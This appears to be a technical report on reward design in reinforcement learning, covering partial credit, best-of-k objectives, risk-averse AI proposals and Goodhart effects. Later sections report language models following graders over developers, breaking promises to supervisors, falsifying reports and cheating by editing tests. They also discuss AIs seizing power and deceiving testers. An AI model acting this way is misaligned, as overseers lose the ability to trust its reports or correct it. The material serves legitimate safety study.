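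Shaping can help methods that learn from each reward as it arrives, such as Q-learning and Sarsa. With shaping, an agent can learn to move towards the platform before it has ever landed on it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates already include the potentials. Shaping can therefore give the agent a head start, but a misleading potential can slow it down. If the foot of the platform has a high potential, the agent may spend a long time there before it learns that it is a dead end.

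A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. Klassen describes a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step and moves in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Since the agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per move, the potential is minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. In another version, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole journey, which gives the agent a temporary reward for reaching that milestone.

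### Dropping the credit once agents succeed

Evolutionary algorithms need a different way to break ties early on. In the capture-the-flag experiment, Nelson and colleagues gave partial credit only to robot controllers that had not won a game. Each generation, every controller played two games against a randomly chosen opponent.

| Result of the two games | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Two wins | 3 |
| A win and a draw | 1 |
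| A win and a loss | 0.5 |
| No win | 0 or less, depending on penalties |

The penalties applied to robots that didn't travel far enough, got stuck or sent their motors commands outside the permitted range. A controller that avoided every penalty but never won had a fitness of 0, so partial credit could not lift it above a controller with a win. Playing for two draws, which would be the natural safe option in this game, earned nothing extra. Two wins were worth six times as much as a win and a loss, which made the score convex.

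Partial credit still helped decide which controllers reproduced while winners were scarce. The fitter half of the population reproduced, so if only a fifth of the controllers won a game, the best losers filled the rest of that half. A risky controller that happened to lose both games could therefore rank below a safe one that never won. Once half the controllers had a win, the penalties no longer affected which ones reproduced.

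Nelson and colleagues evolved two populations in a sequence of increasingly hard mazes and two in the hardest maze only. The best controller from each then played 240 games against a hand-written controller. Two of the four won modest majorities, and starting with easier mazes gave no clear advantage. The researchers suggest that the early partial credit made up for the difficulty of the hardest maze. They did not evolve a population that kept partial credit throughout, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how much dropping the credit contributed.

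The switch to an all-or-nothing score can also come too late. Suppose a policy has learned to walk and now jumps only once in a thousand attempts, and lands three jumps in ten. If the designer switches then, only about one in 200 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. In the experiments with code, starting with credit for each test and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward helped on puzzles the model could almost never solve at first, but made no lasting difference in the controlled comparison. Nelson and colleagues didn't have to choose one switching time for the whole population, because each controller left the partial-credit stage when it won.

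### Scoring several attempts by the best one

A best-of-k objective counts only the highest score from an agent's k attempts. Suppose a safe option always scores 0.6, and a risky one scores 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The risky option's average best score is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Number of attempts (k) | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
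| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Scoring an agent on the best of k attempts encourages risk-taking, because extra attempts raise the chance that the risky option succeeds at least once but don't improve the safe option's score. If the risky option succeeds with probability p and the safe option never fully succeeds, the break-even credit, at which both options score equally, rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the platform game, using the better of two attempts is enough to make jumping score higher than walking.

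The simplest way to train for this objective is to give all k attempts the score of the best one. But then a failed attempt in the same group as a success also becomes more probable, a problem that Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call hitchhiking in *RSPO*. Their method instead credits each attempt with what it adds to the best score.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) describe one way to calculate this in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. An attempt's advantage is the average best score of the sets of k attempts that include it, minus the average for the sets that don't. The next table applies this with k = 2 to the group of two jumps and two walks from the start of the report.

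| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Best-of-two advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, lands | 1 | +0.55 | +0.60 |
| Jump, misses | 0 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Walk | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Walk | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The ordinary calculation discourages a missed jump nine times as strongly as a walk, but the best-of-two calculation discourages them equally, so a miss does less to deter the agent from jumping again. However, if both jumps miss, the walks get +0.13 and the jumps get −0.13, so the agent still learns to walk rather than jump until one of its jumps lands.

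With an all-or-nothing score, the effect is different. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds rises with the success rate of a single attempt, so the two objectives agree on the best way to answer any one question. They disagree about which questions deserve the most training. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) show in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that the best-of-k update for a question is the ordinary one multiplied by

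k(1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹

where w is the model's success rate on the question. Apart from the factor k, this is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is when one more success matters. With k = 8, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time counts about 7.5 times as much as in ordinary training, while one that it gets right half the time counts only a sixteenth as much.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use a related objective that moves smoothly between the average score and the highest one. For an attempt with reward r, it is

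(1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

where E stands for the average over attempts. When β is close to 0, this is nearly the plain average, and as β grows it approaches the highest reward the model can get. The exponential makes the score convex. For the choice between a sure 0.6 and a 30% chance of 1, the risky option comes out ahead once β exceeds about 2.6.

Jiang and colleagues first tried this on a choice between 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action scored 1, but the policy started out concentrated around one that scored 0.6. It stayed at 0.6 under ordinary training and with β below 4, but found the best action when β was 4 or more. No action involved risk, so the method corrected a search failure rather than a badly set score. The researchers also proved that a large enough β makes each update, on average, raise the probability of the best action, which ordinary training does not guarantee.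 Beyond a certain point, however, raising β makes these updates smaller and slows learning.

### Results with language models

The main experiments with language models used mathematics problems with all-or-nothing rewards, so they tested whether these objectives help a model solve more problems, not whether they stop it from settling for partial credit.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO and with earlier methods that train for the best of k attempts. Each pair of figures in the table is the average pass@1 and pass@32 over six sets of competition problems. The last column gives the lowest and highest results among the earlier methods.

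| Model and training problems | GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO | Earlier best-of-k methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% | 16.7–20.9% / 36.6–42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% | 26.2–26.3% / 49.8–51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5% / 40.0% | 26.4% / 44.5% | 22.9–24.4% / 44.8–45.8% |

Risk-seeking GRPO raised pass@32 by 3 to 4.5 percentage points without a noticeable loss in pass@1. The earlier methods mostly gained at least as much on pass@32, but all did worse than GRPO on pass@1. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to easy problems. With several of the earlier methods, the model stops learning from a problem once it solves it often enough, whereas with theirs it continues to learn a little.

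Risk-seeking GRPO made a similar trade on a smaller scale. Compared with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it moved 8% of problems from never solved to solved in up to 40% of attempts, and 3% the other way. It also moved 3% from always solved to solved less reliably, and only 1% the other way. With two of the other models, risk-seeking GRPO still solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had a very large number of attempts.

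One earlier method did much worse than the others, with a pass@1 of 16.7%. It never gave an attempt a negative advantage, so it could not directly discourage failures. Takashiro and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a baseline, which makes the advantages in each group add up to zero. Their method improved average pass@256 over the uncorrected one by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It also did better than ordinary GRPO.

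Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment with graded rewards, in which a correct answer earned between 0.5 and 1 depending on how short it was and a wrong answer earned 0. The results followed the same pattern as with all-or-nothing rewards. But near misses earned nothing, so the model could not settle for a safe answer that was wrong but earned partial credit. The missing experiment is to train a code-writing model on its pass rate, with k = 1 and with k = 4, and count how often it chooses a method that cannot pass every test.

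### When the agent gets only one attempt

Training an agent for several attempts can be a mistake if it will have only one. Zhang and colleagues trained models for k attempts, with k set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the models tended to do best when k matched the number of attempts allowed in the test. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, for example, training with k = 1 gave the best results for a single attempt, and training with k = 8 gave the best results for eight.

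In the example with the sure 0.6, an agent that learned to take the gamble averages 0.3 on a single attempt. This is a loss if the near miss that earns 0.6 is useful in itself, because the agent has given up half the value. If the designer gives partial credit only to help the agent start learning, the agent has improved, from never succeeding to succeeding three times in ten.

A best-of-k objective also assumes that someone can pick out the best attempt and discard the others without consequence. A programmer can do this by running each program on a set of tests, but a car crash cannot be undone. Suppose a completed trip scores 1, a crash −10 and staying parked 0, and that seven trips in ten end in a crash. A single trip averages −6.7, but the best of ten trips averages about 0.69, because crashes count only when all ten trips end in one. The objective would therefore favour driving over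 staying parked, despite the frequent crashes.

### Sub-scores and penalties in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to evolve programs, lets users write their own scoring code. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns them about two ways a combined score can go wrong. If the score is a weighted sum of several sub-scores, the search may raise one and neglect the rest. If the score subtracts a penalty for breaking a constraint, the search may favor programs that break it because they score higher even after the penalty.

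Google Cloud recommends lowering the weight of a sub-score that dominates the total. Suppose one program scores 1 on the second of three sub-scores and 0.1 on the other two, while a balanced program scores 0.35 on all three. With equal weights of 1, the lopsided program leads 1.2 to 1.05. Lowering the second weight below about 0.77 puts the balanced program ahead. Google Cloud expects users to need two or three trial runs to find suitable weights. It also suggests simulating a few possible outcomes beforehand, which lets users check for such break-even points before a full run.

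When a penalty has no effect on the search, the advice is to raise its weight substantially. But a program that does nothing will often break no constraints, so a heavier penalty can reward inaction, as when high collision penalties made simulated flies stand still.

If a higher penalty doesn't work, Google Cloud suggests telling the language model in the task description that any solution that breaks the constraint is invalid, whatever its score. This isn't possible in ordinary evolution, where mutations are random. An instruction can steer the search away from forbidden programs without changing how the remaining ones rank. Google Cloud reports no experiments testing how well any of these measures work.

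### Should designers want cautious agents?

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes deliberately training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to protect people if the AI turns out to have harmful goals, because it would prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

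The paper suggests a utility function of

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility approaches 1 as wealth grows, so even control of the whole world is worth little more than a modest sum. With α at 0.01, any sure payment above about $38 beats the even chance of $100.

Suppose such an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Forethought calculates that a promise of about $394 would be enough for the AI to cooperate. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half of all the resources it could seize. The promise works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win.

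Too much risk aversion would also cause trouble. Suppose an AI could either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It would cooperate if α were 0.01, but steal if α were above about 0.07.

Critics object that making AI risk-averse conflicts with other goals for AI. An AI that runs a company or helps to negotiate a slowdown in AI development may have to take risks to gain resources. They would also prefer an AI that does good work because it has good aims. An AI that works for payment may do only as well as its employers can check, which is a serious weakness in safety research, where good work is hard to recognise. They add that a risk-averse AI might only postpone a rebellion until it was more likely to succeed. Some still accept risk aversion as a fallback.

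Supporters reply that the AI would be cautious only with its own resources. A hedge fund trader may be careful with personal savings, but the fund can use bonuses to encourage sensible risks with its money. Supporters also see risk aversion as a safeguard in case training fails to give an AI good aims. They suggest paying bonuses later, once people can judge the work.

This dispute is about what an AI should prefer, but partial credit can make an agent cautious whatever its attitude to money. A code-writing model that settles for passing 84% of the tests is maximising its average reward. Developers could correct that reward and still make the same model risk-averse about resources.

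If people paid an AI according to its task score, its caution about resources could also make it cautious in its work. Suppose it can choose between a certain near miss that pays $40 and a risky option that pays $100 half the time and nothing otherwise. With α at 0.01, it would choose the near miss, although the risky option pays $50 on average. If the payments were 40 cents and $1, it would take the risk, because its utility is almost a straight line over such small amounts. It would then value the risky option the same as a sure payment of just under 50 cents. Small payments for each task could therefore keep an AI willing to take risks in its work while it remained unwilling to gamble for large amounts of resources.

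## How can one tell what caused the safe choice?

An agent that plays safe looks much the same whatever the cause. To find the cause, a designer has to measure how well the agent performs the risky option and then change one part of the training at a time. There are four explanations to choose between:

- Scoring: the safe option has the higher expected score, even if the agent performs the risky option as well as it can learn to.
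- Search failure: with practice, the risky option would score higher, but training did not get there.
- Selection against variance: the agents can already perform the risky option well enough for it to score higher on average, but selection favours steady scores.
- Lack of ability: a better agent could make the risky option pay, but this one can't, however long it trains.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. Lowering the partial credit corrects the scoring, while an agent that lacks ability may need better sensors or a larger network. If the search failed, easier practice tasks may help. If selection acted against variance, each agent may need more attempts. Standard reinforcement learning ignores variance, so this last cause mainly applies to evolution.

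Lehman separates the first two explanations when he notes that evolution can go wrong even with a correct fitness function, because it may get stuck at a local optimum, a strategy that every small change makes worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI training in general, between a trained system that falls short of its training objective and a training objective that falls short of the true goal.

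### Testing a population that walks

Suppose 100 agents evolve in a windy version of the platform game. Each makes one attempt per generation, in its own gust of wind, and leaves offspring in proportion to its score. Landing on the platform scores 1, ending at its foot scores 0.4, and falling into the pit scores 0. After 500 generations, nearly all the agents walk to the foot of the platform.

The designer first checks how often agents landed on the platform, separately from the points they earned at the foot. The average score rose to 0.40, but the landing rate never exceeded 3% of attempts. The designer could not have learned this from the average alone, because a population of jumpers that landed 40% of the time would also score 0.40. All four explanations fit so far. If landings had risen and then fallen, the agents would have learned to jump and then stopped, which would point to the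 scoring or to selection against variance. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues kept separate records of this kind for their code-writing models.

Next, the designer writes two reference strategies by hand. One walks to the foot, and the other waits for the wind to drop and then jumps. The jumper lands 70 times in 100, so it scores 0.70 against the walker's 0.40. It also ranks first under the intended objective, by 0.70 to 0. So the scoring can be to blame only if the evolved agents cannot learn to jump nearly as well. If the best jumper anyone could write had landed 35 times in 100, the walker would have scored higher, by 0.40 to 0.35, even though the jumper still did better on the intended objective. The designer could then have blamed the scoring without further tests.

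The designer then forces the evolved agents to jump. They land 12 times in 100, so at their present skill, walking scores higher. This is evidence that selection against variance did not cause the walking, because it could do so only if jumps already averaged more than 0.4. Che and colleagues ran the same kind of test by forcing a language model to answer easy questions that it had started to decline. It was nearly always right, so lack of ability could not explain why it had stopped answering.

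To see whether the agents could learn to jump, the designer removes the credit for standing at the foot and lets them evolve further. They come to land 65% of their jumps, which rules out an inability to learn. The designer then restores the credit of 0.4, adds ten walkers so that both behaviours are present, and resumes evolution. If the scoring or selection against variance had caused the original behaviour, the walkers would take over again. Instead, they leave about six offspring in the next generation and soon die out.

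Varying the credit gives a further check. If the scoring alone decided the outcome, the population would switch from jumping to walking at the same break-even credit wherever evolution began. Practised jumpers still jump at a credit of 0.6 and change to walking at 0.7, as expected from their 65% success rate. Beginners, who land 5% of their jumps, learn to jump if the credit is 0.02 but end up walking if it is 0.1. For credits between about 0.05 and 0.65, the outcome depends on the starting point, as expected from a search failure. Jueng's gridworld agent behaved like the beginners when it kept going to the nearby pit even though the goal scored higher.

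This check is less reliable with group-normalised advantages, as in GRPO, because even a tiny partial credit can push a policy early in training towards the safe option. A designer using GRPO should therefore also run the check on a policy that already succeeds fairly often.

Finally, the designer repeats the original run with 1,000 agents, and again with 20 attempts per agent. The agents walk in both runs. Either change should weaken selection against variance, which was already weak. With 100 agents and separate gusts, it lowers the practised jumpers' break-even credit only from 0.65 to about 0.646. The effect could have been large if all the agents had faced the same gust.

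If the larger population had learned to jump, the result would have been ambiguous, because more agents also try more mutations and may overcome a search failure. The designer could then have turned mutation off and let practised jumpers compete with walkers, so that search could not affect the result.

In this example, the cause is a search failure, although partial credit contributed to it by making jumping score worse on average than walking for beginners. Causes can also combine. If practice had raised the landing rate only to 30%, the agents would have walked because of both their limited ability and the credit of 0.4. Either better jumping ability or a credit below 0.3 would then have changed the outcome.

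| Result | Scoring | Search failure | Selection against variance | Lack of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 0.40 with few landings | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Hand-written jumper outscores walker | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Forced jumps land 12% of the time | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |
| With practice, 65% of jumps land | Against | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Practised jumpers keep jumping | Against | Fits | Against | No prediction |
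| Switching point depends on the start | Against | Fits | Against | No prediction |
| More agents or attempts change nothing | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |

### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Ranking reference strategies needs no training, so a designer can do it before the first run. Knox and colleagues did this when they compared driving with staying parked under published driving rewards. They converted the indifference point, the success probability p at which the two score the same, into a distance:

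kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. On 10 km trips, under a reward with p at 0.1, as in the earlier example, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car travels more than about 6 km per crash. To raise that threshold to 100,000 km, p would have to be about 0.9999, and the penalty for a crash would have to be about 10,000 times the reward for a completed trip.

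Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions among 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, raising the crash rate 37-fold to represent drunk drivers. All nine rewards allowed crash rates far above that.

One likely reason is the way researchers choose rewards. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. Researchers who work this way can mistake a search failure for a scoring problem. Reducing the crash penalty may get a parked car moving, but the reward will still penalize crashes too lightly once the car has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

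They also found that at least 13 of 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Of the eight such papers they examined closely, none explicitly separated these rewards from the true reward, so a reader could not tell how much of a car's score came from reaching its destination.

Later work turned the comparison into a number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward agrees with a person's rankings. Without ties, it is

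(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. It runs from −1 to 1. Potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged when all the attempts start from the same distribution of states.

Their example gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so the reward ranks driving it above leaving it parked. A person who would leave that car parked but otherwise agrees with the reward matches it on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. The penalty for a crash would have to exceed 90 points for the coefficient to reach 1. The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so it can be fairly high even when one disagreement is serious.

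The comparison has to include gambles to reveal whether partial credit is too high. Anyone would rank landing on the platform above standing at its foot, and standing there above falling into the pit, and any credit between 0 and 1 for standing at the foot gives that same order. One such gamble is the choice between a certain near miss and a 30% chance of landing.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps designers by asking 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Six saw the coefficient after each change and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of test flights, compared with 20% for the second group's. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were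 small and their averages uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. The practitioners worked from rankings of single video clips, so the study does not show whether the coefficient helps people set the right tolerance for risk.

Driving rewards have also changed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes some that make the crash penalty depend on speed and others that penalise getting too close to other vehicles. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a reward with explicit risk terms cut the collision rate in dense traffic from about 62% with simpler versions to 38.8%. A collision rate depends on the reward and how well the car learned, so it cannot replace the indifference point, which depends on the reward alone.

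### When a higher score means fewer successes

A proxy is a score that stands in for the intended objective. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means that training on a proxy first improves performance on the intended objective and then harms it.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often training on a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and a version of cliff walking. They drew a true reward at random, mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality, and trained on each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

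The explanation is geometric. Suppose a cleaning robot has an hour per room to divide between sweeping and mopping. The owner values an hour of sweeping at 1 and an hour of mopping at 2, but the score reverses these values. The robot starts with a tenth of an hour of each and always makes the change that raises its score fastest.

| Stage | Sweeping (hours) | Mopping (hours) | Score | Value to the owner |
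|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The hour is full | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

While the robot has spare time, it does more of both jobs, and both totals rise. Once the hour is full, it can raise its score only by giving up mopping for sweeping, which makes the owner worse off. Karwowski and colleagues describe the same pattern geometrically, treating every policy as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy roughly straight in the direction the proxy favours until it hits a face, then along that face, which may lead away from the true objective.

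Their early-stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, when both are drawn as directions. Training stops when

gain in proxy per unit of distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

In the cleaning example, the angle is about 37° and the arrow's length is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The robot gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first but only 0.71 once the hour is full. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops the robot there, at the best point on its path. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.58, and the robot would end up doing no mopping at all.

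With a correct limit, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments. But it is pessimistic, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. It lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that stopping early limits how much an agent can gain but does not separate real progress from false progress.

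If the success rate falls while the score rises, that is useful evidence that training did reach the risky option. The absence of a fall is weak evidence about the cause. In the platform game, a population that walks from the beginning has no successes to lose, even when its partial credit is far too high, and stopping its training early would not help.

In the later model of *Take Goodhart Seriously*, whether the harm occurs depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are compared with extreme values of the true goal. As large errors become more common, strong optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal.

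*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a remedy that allows training to continue. It starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward under that policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For example, average speed tracks commuting time well in normal traffic, but not once self-driving cars are trained to maximise it. Penalising policies for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy prevented reward hacking in tests on traffic, pandemic control, blood glucose and language models.

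Penalizing departures from the base policy could make a cautious agent's problem worse. If the base policy always walks to the foot of the platform, the penalty discourages jumping too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

### Whose preferences does a language model follow?

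The tests so far treat the score as an external influence on the agent. A language model may also have learned what graders tend to reward, and may choose the safe option because it predicts that a grader will prefer it. When the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' wishes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and the users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whom the model follows. The documents never showed a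 model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers had to change both parties' preferences together because, in early trials that described only one party's preferences, models assumed that others would agree. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they think the tester wants.

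The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The first tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often followed the grader over users, developers and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

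They then gave the earliest and latest versions a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
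| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. It preferred the grader's coding style by 86 percentage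 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

A behavioural test shows what a model does under its current beliefs, while this method estimates what it would do under different ones. The late version of o3 would have looked honest to anyone who tested it only after it had learned that graders reward honesty. A model might also say "I don't know" in tests because it expects credit for it, then guess when it believes nobody is grading it. Researchers could test this by teaching one copy that graders reward abstaining while users want a best guess, and teaching another copy the reverse. Højmark and colleagues did not test abstention.

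The upward trend comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on the documents may also change a model in unintended ways. The researchers needed many attempts to make the documents work, so a small difference between copies could mean either that a model does not follow the grader or that it failed to absorb the new beliefs. More capable models might detect the change to their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise behave.

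### Objectives that are hard to measure and options nobody listed

A designer can easily count landings on a platform, but often cannot measure the whole objective. For example, a program can pass every test and still be incorrect, and a completed trip may have frightened the passengers. In such cases, the record of full successes is another proxy, and an agent that seems to succeed may be collecting near misses that are recorded as full successes.

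Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest splitting such an objective into measurable parts. If a part becomes visible only after training, the designer can measure something that causes it instead. If an agent could game one measure, the designer can add others so that satisfying all of them requires roughly the intended behaviour. Shi and Knox then set the weights by asking people to choose between invented outcomes. Their method assumes that some set of measures captures each objective, and they advise reconsidering the objective if none does.

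Reference strategies have a different weakness, since a designer can only write down the ones they think of. Looking at typical behaviour may not reveal the others. Suppose a language model produces one kind of output once in a thousand attempts, and the score overrates it. A random sample of 200 outputs will miss it 82% of the time, but training on that score can make it common.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask experts to check the kinds of outputs that training is likely to produce. They sample from a model already trained on the flawed score, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs, and use the experts' labels to correct the score before the final training. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattering users, this reduced reward hacking, but the same correction based on the original model's outputs did not.

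A designer of game-playing agents could borrow the idea by training a few agents on the draft score, watching the highest scorers and adding their strategies to the list. This would reveal safe options the designer had overlooked. It is less likely to reveal a risky option that is hard to reach through training, and if the designer has not thought of that option either, the safe choice will look like the best one available.
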